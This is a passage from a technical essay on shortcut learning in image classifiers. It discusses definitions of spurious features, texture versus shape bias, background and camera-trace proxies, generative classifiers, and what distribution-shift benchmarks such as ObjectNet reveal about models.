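$$\text{training: } z_{spurious} \not\perp y \mid z_{core} \qquad \text{use: } z_{spurious} \perp y \mid z_{core}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". In training, the spurious part adds information about the label y beyond what the core part provides, but in later use it adds none. For example, a blurred outline alone might make a dog 70% likely. If seeing a kennel raises this to 95% in the training photographs but leaves it at 70% in drone pictures, the kennel is spurious.

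This definition leaves out some proxies. When the core part already determines the label, nothing else can add information about it, so the chest drain would not count as spurious on X-rays that clearly show the collapsed lung, even if a classifier depended on the drain alone.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) sorts earlier definitions of a shortcut into three kinds. Some define it as a feature that works on pictures like the training ones but fails under a distribution shift, some as a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, and some as a feature that tiny changes to the picture can destroy. The third kind excludes a kennel fence, because faint noise doesn't hide it. It also excludes the number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit, a feature that Tramèr and colleagues suspected of being too robust.

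Their own definition compares two features, A and B, for a particular model f. They take pairs of pictures that differ in A and agree in B, and compute

$$S_A = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)} - \delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)}\big]$$

where Y is the true label and δ is 1 if its two subscripts are equal and 0 if not. S_B is the same quantity for pairs that differ in B and agree in A. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A is smaller than S_B, and the shortcut bias is (S_B − S_A)/2.

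Let A be "kennel" and B be "dog", and suppose the model answers "dog" if and only if the image contains a kennel. A dog in a kennel and a dog on a beach have the same label but get different answers, so S_A = 0 − 1 = −1. A dog in a kennel and an empty kennel have different labels but get the same answer, so S_B = 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the highest possible value. A model that responds only to dogs scores 0 on both kinds of pair and has a bias of 0.

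Li and colleagues prove that any model that is right about some pictures and wrong about others has a shortcut relative to the core feature, which is the feature that matches the label on every picture. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because in most cases the model's own answer qualifies as the shortcut. For a template matcher that accepts only side-on dogs, "dog seen side-on" is a shortcut with a bias of 1. This definition is too broad to separate the rows of the table. We need a narrower one, in which a proxy is something that can be present without the target.

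### Why training produces proxies

The usual explanation is an argument from underdetermination, meaning that the training data fit more than one rule:

1. Training rewards a network for agreeing with the labels on the training pictures.
2. Several different rules agree with those labels.
3. Networks tend to learn the simplest such rule.
4. So nothing in training selects the rule that people intended.

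The loss depends only on the network's answers and the labels, so it does not directly favor the target over a proxy that gives the same answers. If a two-class classifier gives the right answer a probability p, the loss falls by about 1 − p for each unit that the score for that answer rises. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once a proxy has made the network confident in the right answer for a picture, that picture hardly changes the weights, whether or not the network has learned the target.

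The second premise holds completely for the X-rays with drains. Pal, Varshney and Rai point out in *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) that something similar often happens when researchers pool medical images from institutions with different equipment and procedures. If one hospital supplied all the patients with a disease and another all the healthy ones, every image of the disease would come from the first hospital's scanner. The images and labels alone then couldn't determine whether the classifier should detect the disease or the scanner.

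In most collections of photographs the match is looser. Suppose half the pictures show a dog, and the presence or absence of a kennel correctly predicts whether there is a dog in 95% of them. A network that uses only the kennel can't get its average loss below about 0.20, whereas one that detects dogs can get close to zero. The loss therefore favours detecting dogs, and the conclusion in step 4 is too strong. But a network can also reach a loss near zero by using the kennel for the 95% and memorising the rest. It would then get about 19 out of 20 held-out pictures right, so it would appear to have learned to detect dogs.

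The third premise is simplicity bias. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that networks rely more on a simple spurious feature than on a complex one, even if the complex one is more informative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if that feature is frequent and stronger than the core one, but it does not strictly define "strength". Unless strength and simplicity can be measured before training, the premise may be circular, because a feature could be called strong or simple only because the network learned it first.

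Li and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the others, with the digits coloured red or green so that colour served as a shortcut. The network learned the colour quickly, but the digit itself became dominant later in training. Noise in the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, and smaller batches, meaning fewer pictures for each adjustment of the weights, weakened it. The task is small, and their theory of the effect assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. Still, the results suggest that a network learns a proxy early because it is simple, and that the training method affects how long the proxy stays dominant.

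### Recognising objects from small patches

For ImageNet, the second premise has unusually direct support, because Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that follows a different rule from the one people would describe. They changed ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer covers only a small patch of the photograph. The network, called BagNet, scores every patch separately for each class c and averages the scores:

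$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c^{\top}\varphi(x_p)$$

Here x_p is one of P patches, φ turns it into 2,048 numbers, and w_c holds the weights for class c. The formula does not depend on where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge note that for such a model, five separate wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle.

With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the photograph, the network ranked the correct class among its top five for 80.5% of the test images, which matches AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches it did so for 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore classify most of ImageNet without any information about how an object's parts fit together.

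The patches with the highest scores show what it uses instead:

- For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.
- For flamingos, they show beaks, which leads to confusion with storks.
- For grooms, they show the place where a suit meets a neck.

Only the fingers are clearly a proxy. A beak is part of a flamingo, so a detector that confuses a flamingo's beak with a stork's is using the right feature but isn't specific enough. The backgrounds mattered less than one might expect, and the forest behind a deer had little effect on the network's output.

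BagNet proves that such a rule exists, but ordinary networks might follow another. To check, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept the local texture but destroyed the overall arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional classifier, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. When they covered parts of photographs separately and together, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on VGG-16's score, as they would in BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts more, so they resemble BagNet less.

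### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence about what ordinary networks use comes from pictures in which two clues disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that redraws one picture with the texture of another, which gave them, for instance, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, and all four networks they tested had classified the original pictures correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. The score counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

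$$B_{shape} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

People's answers matched the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 42.9% for AlexNet and 31.2% for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). A network can therefore contain good curve detectors and still give the answer that matches the texture most of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape score was 81%, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures rather than the architecture. BagNet with 9-pixel patches put the right class among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of the repainted ones, because the repainting had removed most of the local clues.

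Texture was also useful. The network trained only on repainted pictures correctly labeled 60% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76% for the standard one. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%.

#### Doubts about the method

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three flaws in the experiment. The "textures" included colour and bits of shape. They covered the background as well as the object, which favours them in a network that adds up evidence over the whole picture. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. A network may also follow the more conspicuous clue when clues conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures.

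They therefore removed one clue at a time from 800 photographs. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. A filter smoothed away texture but kept edges, and a greyscale version removed colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
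|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces even that dependence. Comparing people with networks under the same treatment is sound, but comparing different treatments is riskier because, by the group's own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have lowered the 80%. Shuffling also adds edges that ordinary photographs lack, as they acknowledge.

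Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people could recognise the clues in the original conflict images. Agreement among 88 participants was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, where 1 means that everyone gives the same answer and 0 means chance agreement. Convolutional networks choosing freely among all their classes identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so the score depends on a minority of the answers. Because the score is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how much a network uses either clue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

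Their replacement has 6,000 images in 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image contains only one of the two clues. The network ranks all its classes for each image, and its score for a clue is the average, over the images with that clue, of 1 divided by the rank of the right class. If the right class comes first, second and fourth in three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one.

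The new images are easier to recognise, but they show only that ResNet-50 can use either clue alone, not which clue determines its answer when both are present. The near-even result also depends partly on which classes Kim and colleagues picked. One of their arguments for the new test is that its results match their expectations about which training methods should increase the use of shape, but this is weak support if those expectations are wrong.

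The criticism of the ratio also applies to newer work such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which measures shape bias with conflict images and the same formula.

ResNet-50 with basic training seems to depend on local detail much more than people do, whether or not that detail is called texture. It is less clear that this makes texture a proxy. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and images of cats with elephant skin are made only for experiments. Drawings, silhouettes and statues often lack the object's usual texture, so a detector that will meet them needs to use shape as well. In other fields, texture is some of the best evidence available. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture reduced performance far more for networks trained on satellite and aerial images than for networks trained on ordinary photographs,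 probably because a field or a residential area has a typical pattern but no typical outline. Their medical classifiers depended most on colour.

### Animals against unfamiliar backgrounds

Background is a better candidate for a proxy because it is never part of the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe a commercial image-tagging service that correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture but gave a cow on a beach tags such as "water" and "seashore", without "cow". Because these are single photographs, they also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal sets them off. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene.

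"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned to identify 15 kinds of animal from pictures taken at ten of the sites. It was then tested on pictures from the same sites on other days and from nine new sites.

| Pictures | Error at the training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
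| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled at new sites, even when the images were cropped to the animal. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but should have removed most of it if the background were the only cause. A crop keeps some of the vegetation, along with the lighting, the camera type and the animals' usual distance and angle, all of which differ between sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

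*WildIng* (2026) combines these images with photographs from the African savanna to test how a wildlife classifier performs when the region changes.

One objection is that the background is real evidence, since each site in the collection had its own mix of species. If 90% of the animals at one site are coyotes, then "coyote" is a good guess for any blurred shape there, and a network that ignored the site would make more mistakes. The same guess would usually be wrong at a site where only 40% are coyotes. Stojnić and colleagues make the general point that relying on a correlation does harm when the correlation changes. The background can therefore be a sound cue until the camera is moved, when it becomes a proxy.

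People use context too. When an animal is too hard to identify in one frame, biologists often look at the other frames in the same sequence. Beery and colleagues did something similar by taking the network's most confident answer for the whole sequence, which reduced the error on whole pictures from new sites from 41.0% to 34.5%. But the other frames show the same animal a second earlier, whereas the scenery shows only where the camera stands. People also use scenery as a hint, but they can ignore it when the animal is in plain view, as they do when they recognise a cow on a beach. A proxy detector is faulty because it uses the context in place of the target, so it responds to a kennel with no dog in it.

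### Traces of the camera

Some proxies are invisible, such as the faint marks that cameras and image programs leave in the pixels. These marks depend on the lens settings, the camera model and how the file was compressed. Stojnić and colleagues studied why they are registered by vision encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. They suspected the reason was that pictures of different things tend to come from different equipment. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

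To test this, they created the correlation themselves by randomly assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. Each training picture got its class's setting with some probability and a random setting otherwise. As the probability rose, ResNet-50's internal representation carried more information about the compression, and the compression interfered more with recognising objects. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell only when the correlation was strong.

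On test pictures compressed by the same scheme, accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation, so a held-out test from the same source would have favored networks that relied on the proxy. The networks also became more sensitive to marks unrelated to the experiment, such as those left by resizing or by the make of the camera. They seem to have learned to use faint pixel-level marks in general.

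The natural correlations are far weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG setting is 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version are more sensitive, but their training methods also differed slightly. In an experiment closer to real conditions, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The encoder trained on the set with the strongest association confused camera with content most and was the worst at recognising objects.

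A feature that people can't see can still be the right one for a task. Marks left by a camera, for example, are reasonable evidence for telling photographs from computer-generated pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 from these experiments was right about 57% of the time on this task, where guessing gives 50%, and the versions trained with strong compression correlations did better. The same sensitivity that is a fault in an object detector is an advantage in a detector of generated images.

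### Whether the objective matters

If the loss stops rewarding a network once a proxy has done the job, a different loss might help. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how likely a picture is given its label, and then chooses the label with the highest value of

$$p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

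A classifier can predict the label "dog" from a kennel alone, but describing photographs of dogs requires describing the dogs too. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, therefore expected generative classifiers, which model the whole image, to learn the target along with the proxy. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the program adds noise to it, has the model estimate that noise once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error.

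In the Waterbirds test, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. On each classifier's worst combination of bird and background, the generative classifier was right 79.4% of the time and an ordinary one 32.2%. The generative classifier also did better on four other tests, though on one, which asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, balancing the classes did almost as well (68.9%, against 69.4% for the generative classifier). On a collection of online comments, the generative classifier gained eight points on the worst group but lost almost eleven on the ordinary test.

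The diffusion models had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million, so size might explain the difference. Larger ResNets did no better, but they were still much smaller than the diffusion models. The comment data allow a fairer comparison because Li and colleagues trained the same architecture at the same size with each objective. Accuracy on the worst group was 61.4% with the generative objective and 35.7% with the discriminative one.

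They also measured the size of each training example's gradient. In the discriminative model, the gradients from comments that fitted the proxy soon fell to almost zero. In the generative model these gradients didn't fade, which supports the explanation that the ordinary loss gives a model little more to learn from once it has learned the proxy.

A simple example shows what a generative classifier prefers. Li and colleagues used artificial data in which the label is 1 or −1. The target feature is the label plus random variation with standard deviation σ, and the proxy has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Their generative method, linear discriminant analysis, gives each independent feature a weight equal to the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. If the proxy is always 1 or −1, and there is plenty of data, the weights are:

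| Feature | Difference of averages | Variance within a class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, σ = 0.15 | 2 | 0.0225 | 89 |
| Target, σ = 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 | 5.6 |
| Proxy, right 90% of the time | 1.6 | 0.36 | 4.4 |
| Proxy, always right | 2 | 0 | unlimited |

With σ = 0.15 the method nearly ignores the proxy, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it needed only 16 training examples to do so. With σ = 0.6 it gives the two features similar weights, and they found that it did worse than a discriminative method on both ordinary and shifted data. The last row corresponds to the X-rays with the drains. A generative classifier favours whichever feature goes with the label most consistently, so if that is the proxy, switching from a discriminative to a generative objective makes things worse. Such classifiers are also currently too slow for most practical purposes, because the diffusion model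 has to process each image many times for every label.

Pal and colleagues train a network to describe each picture by a list of separate numbers, and treat the numbers that correlate most strongly with the label as likely shortcuts. While training the classifier, they add the most noise to those numbers, which forces it to rely more on the weakly correlated ones. They report that this works even when no training picture separates the proxy from the target, and that it does no harm when there is no proxy.

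The two assumptions conflict only if "the target" is a single feature. In Li and colleagues' artificial data, the target is one number that follows the label closely. In Pal and colleagues' networks, a target such as a bird's shape may be spread over many numbers, each weakly related to the label, while the background colour is one number strongly related to it. Which assumption fits a new collection of images depends on how its proxies and targets vary, and the labels don't contain that information.

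## What distribution shift reveals about a detector

If nearly every dog in a collection of photographs is in a kennel, the photographs and their labels can't show whether a detector has learned to recognize dogs or kennels. A distribution shift can, because it introduces pictures in which features that used to occur together appear separately. To learn anything from a shift, an investigator has to know what changed, and in most real shifts several things change at once.

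### Four things that can change

Suppose that four choices determine each photograph in a collection: whether it shows a dog (y), what it shows instead if there is no dog (k), whether there is a kennel (z), and the pose, lighting and sharpness (n). If the last three are independent of one another once y is fixed, the probability of any combination is

$$P(y,k,z,n) = P(y)\,P(k \mid y)\,P(z \mid y)\,P(n \mid y)$$

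A shift can change any factor on the right:

- P(n | y) is the nuisance variation. It changes when a drone photographs every dog from above, or when the pictures are blurred or dark.
- P(z | y) is the link between proxy and target. It changes when the dogs move to a beach, or when kennels stand empty.
- P(k | y) is the set of distractors. It changes when the pictures without dogs show wolves instead of furniture.
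- P(y) is the class frequency. It changes when dogs become rare.

Li and colleagues use two broader terms, subpopulation shift and domain shift. In a subpopulation shift, the mix of groups changes, as when a network that learned "blond" from photographs with very few blond men has to label many of them. In a domain shift, the pictures come from a new source, such as a fourth hospital after training on slides from three. A new hospital may stain its slides differently and treat different patients, so a domain shift can change all four factors.

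### Which errors each shift causes

On an ordinary test of 100 pictures with a dog and 100 without, three hypothetical faulty detectors each miss 5 dogs and give 5 false alarms. One accepts only dogs seen from the side, one accepts anything that looks like a dog or a wolf, and one responds to kennels. The table gives invented numbers of misses and false alarms for new tests that each change one thing.

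| What the new test changes | Side-view detector | Dog-or-wolf detector | Kennel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 misses, 5 false alarms | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| All dogs seen from above | 60, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| All other pictures show wolves | 5, 5 | 5, 80 | 5, 5 |
| All dogs outside kennels | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 100, 5 |
| All other pictures show empty kennels | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 100 |

Narrow tolerance causes misses, and weak specificity causes false alarms. A detector that relies on a proxy cue can make either error, missing targets that lack the cue or giving false alarms when the cue appears elsewhere.

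The kind of error is therefore not enough to identify the fault. If a drone photographs 100 dogs running loose, the side-view detector misses 60 and the kennel detector misses all of them, but neither produces more false alarms. To tell the two faults apart, the investigator needs a test that changes the dogs' pose and keeps the kennels in place.

Class frequency is different because it can leave both error rates alone. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of pictures that show a dog, the share of alarms that are correct is

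$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a dog detector has a hit rate of h = 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05. When half the pictures show dogs, 95% of the pictures it flags do too, but when one picture in a hundred shows a dog, the same detector is right about only 16% of the pictures it flags.

Most published tests report only accuracy. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of one class is that class's hit rate, so it shows how often the classifier missed the class but not which other classes received the false alarms.

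### Household objects in odd places

People usually photograph a chair upright in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to photograph objects at home in less usual ways. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera positions (above, at 45 degrees or from the side) and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation on a plain box with labelled faces to avoid steering workers towards a typical chair. The group threw out about half of the 95,824 photographs, many of which showed a computer screen instead of a real object. That left 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

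Six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. The newer networks scored higher on both datasets, but the gap remained.

Barbu and colleagues then tried to explain the drop using ResNet-152, which labelled 29% of the pictures correctly. For each class they ranked the backgrounds from best to worst, then averaged over the classes. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher on the best background than on the worst. The gap was 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera position, and keeping only the better conditions brought accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, took this as ruling out other main causes, such as lighting.

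The ranking makes that argument weaker than it looks. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per background. If the background made no difference and the network were right 29% of the time, its accuracy on 40 pictures would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{40}} \approx 0.07$$

The best of four such samples beats the worst by about two standard deviations on average, or roughly 15 points. Chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one reported for backgrounds, although the chance gap would be smaller in classes that the network nearly always gets right or wrong. Chance would give a gap of about 10 points for three camera positions. Picking the best conditions for each class also picks the luckiest samples. Background and viewpoint very probably matter, but this breakdown is poor evidence of how much. The overall drop doesn't depend on the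 ranking.

In a second, more informative experiment, the group retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet pictures and tested it on the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. On 11 other collections, 8 pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. The slow improvement on ObjectNet suggests that the network's earlier layers don't give similar activations to usual and unusual views of a chair, because a new last layer should have adapted quickly if they did.

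Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ObjectNet pictures show cluttered rooms, while ImageNet pictures tend to show one object close up. He cropped all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the classes the two datasets share to a box around the labelled object. With his code, cropping raised the networks' accuracy by 20 to 30 points, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. But his scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and compared with the published scores, cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points of the accuracy lost between ImageNet and ObjectNet. He estimated that at least 15 points of the loss would remain even under generous assumptions, and he agreed that the networks do badly on ObjectNet.

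Cropping removes the other objects and probably makes the labelled one larger in the network's input. Some of the ObjectNet drop therefore comes from clutter and object size, which are not proxies.

### Vehicles at every angle

Researchers can control an object's pose more precisely in rendered images than in photographs. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier, labelled 83% of the ordinary views correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so rendering alone did not lower its accuracy. When a program chose the position and rotation at random, the median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

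The 97% is hard to interpret because the random poses include objects far from the camera, which are tiny in the picture, and correct answers were concentrated among the nearer ones. Without people's scores on the same pictures, nobody can tell how many of the 97% were recognisable. The group also started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and drew new values for one setting at a time. These tests are more useful, and the table gives their medians.

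| Setting changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change found to cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Turning left or right | 69% | 10° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards | 83% | 8° |
| Rotating sideways | 81% | 9° |

The pictures had no scenery, so a missing background cue can't explain these errors. The network lacked tolerance to pose. This also fits its far higher accuracy on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

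Two of the other results show less than they seem to. Changing the lighting between bright, medium and dark altered an object's accuracy by a median of at most 2.29 points, but accuracy was already near zero and had little room to fall. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence, but in a separate test it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the overlap was close to inevitable. YOLOv3 was trained on a different dataset and was wrong 75.5% of the time, which is better evidence that the problem extends beyond ImageNet.

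The mistakes were also spread widely, with the 30 objects together receiving 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. A miss for "school bus" is a false alarm for some other class, so the poor tolerance of a few detectors shows up as poor specificity in almost all the others.

### Shifts of a few pixels

It is surprising that a two-pixel shift can change a convolutional network's output, because the network's design is supposed to handle shifts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces the problem to layers that skip positions to save computation. By the sampling theorem, a basic result in signal processing, samples can represent a pattern faithfully only if it repeats less than once every two samples. Activation maps often contain finer detail than the remaining positions can represent. The table shows what happens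 to a sharp peak when a layer keeps only the first and third of four positions, with and without a blur that mixes neighbouring values beforehand.

| Activations | Kept | Largest kept value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| The same, shifted by one position | 0, 9 | 9 |
| 2.25, 4.5, 2.25, 0 (blurred) | 2.25, 2.25 | 2.25 |
| The blurred row, shifted by one position | 0, 4.5 | 4.5 |

Without the blur, a shift of one position makes the peak vanish or reappear. With the blur, the largest value still doubles, but the kept values add up to 4.5 before and after the shift, so a later layer that sums them gives the same answer.

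Azulay and Weiss found that training a network on randomly shifted pictures teaches it to ignore shifts only in pictures very similar to typical training photographs. So a network that tolerates shifts in one kind of picture may not tolerate them in another. Some tests of small shifts also cropped the picture or changed its overall statistics, so part of the measured effect may not come from the shift itself.

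### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, every classifier lost accuracy but the ranking barely changed. If each network is a point on a graph, with its old accuracy on one axis and its new accuracy on the other, the points lie close to a straight line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It provides a baseline for judging a particular network:

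$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{new} - (a + b\,A_{old})$$

A_old and A_new are the network's accuracies on the old and new pictures, and a and b are the intercept and slope of the line fitted to ordinary networks. If a is −20 percentage points and b is 1.1, a network with an old accuracy of 80% should score 68% on the new pictures. If it scores 74%, its effective robustness is 6 points, and if it scores 68%, it has none, even if older networks scored lower.

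If many networks with different designs fall on one line, the drop depends mostly on the two sets of pictures and on what the networks have in common, so it is weak evidence about any one network. A network well above the line is more interesting because it must be doing something the others aren't.

On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues' generative classifier did far better than an ordinary classifier on the worst combination of bird and background. It was also more accurate on the ordinary test, 96.8% against 88.8%, and the relationship between its two accuracies followed the same trend as for ordinary networks. The same was true on satellite images. On the blond-hair and online-comment tests it was above the trend, which is better evidence that it depends on different features. Results on tissue slides from a new hospital were too noisy to show whether it was above the trend.

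When networks' scores on shifted images are plotted against their ordinary scores, the points won't necessarily form a rising line. If networks improved their ordinary scores by detecting kennels more reliably, they would do worse on dogs at the beach, and their points would slope downwards.

### People and machines on the same odd poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, supplied the human scores that the earlier rotation tests lacked. They took 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes and drew each one, without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations. They then used EfficientNet, a network that had done very well on odd poses, to pick one rotation of each object that it labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. Six objects had no wrongly labelled rotation to include, so the test had 147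 pictures. For each picture, the viewer chose between the right label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated as plausible, so guessing would score 50%.

The 24 human participants looked at the pictures either for as long as they liked or for 40 or 150 milliseconds before a flickering pattern appeared. The models were five image classifiers and seven vision-language models, which connect pictures with text and most of which can answer questions about pictures.

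| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The classifiers' 67.1% is what a viewer would score by recognising only about a third of the objects and guessing the rest, since recognising a share s gives an expected score of s + (1 − s)/2.

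The selection of the pictures was unfair to networks, because EfficientNet had already mislabelled nearly half of the rotated ones. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others, while people were nearly perfect on both. Even by the fairer number, 80.0%, the classifiers lost about 20 points on poses that a similar network had labelled correctly. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the loss, since the classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on objects tilted by only 10 degrees.

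How hard a picture is for people turned out to depend on how long they see it. With 40 ms, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the classifiers. They failed on different pictures, however. Ollikka and colleagues measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that two viewers both get right or both get wrong, c_exp is the share expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of the pictures by chance, and if they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. Networks agreed with each other more than with people. The pictures were chosen because they had fooled a network, which may have increased that agreement, but the examples also suggest that networks and people make different mistakes. The networks called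 a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while people given 40 ms had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade.

Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people given unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that its training data may have contained more rotated objects or the object models used in the test, which were available online. Google has published too little about the training to show which reasons apply. Scores also varied with the wording of the question. A different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the poses that had fooled EfficientNet.

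### From a fall in accuracy to a proxy

A common inference from such tests is that a network that does worse on new pictures must have relied on a proxy. Written out, it has three premises:

1. The network is less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones.
2. The new pictures are no harder than the old ones, and their labels follow the same standard.
3. A network that detected the target itself would do equally well on both.

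It follows that the network used something else, which the shift took away.

The first premise is a measurement and is usually sound if both sets cover the same classes. The second is often false. Recht and colleagues removed almost all of the drop by keeping the easiest pictures, and Borji found ObjectNet photographs of objects, such as a shovel and a tennis racket, that even people could hardly identify. He also found some plainly wrong labels and several pairs of easily confused classes, such as "bath towel" and "dishrag or hand towel".

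The third premise is the weakest, because it assumes that detecting the right thing includes detecting it in every form. The side-view detector in the invented table responds only to dogs, yet it misses 60 of 100 dogs seen from above. The results on rotated objects without a background are probably mostly failures of this kind. So a fall in accuracy supports "the network used a proxy" only after other explanations have been ruled out.

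| Other explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder pictures | People do the same task on the same pictures | People stay accurate |
| Different labelling | Accept every label that people judge correct | The gap remains |
| Clutter or small objects | Crop to the object | The gap remains |
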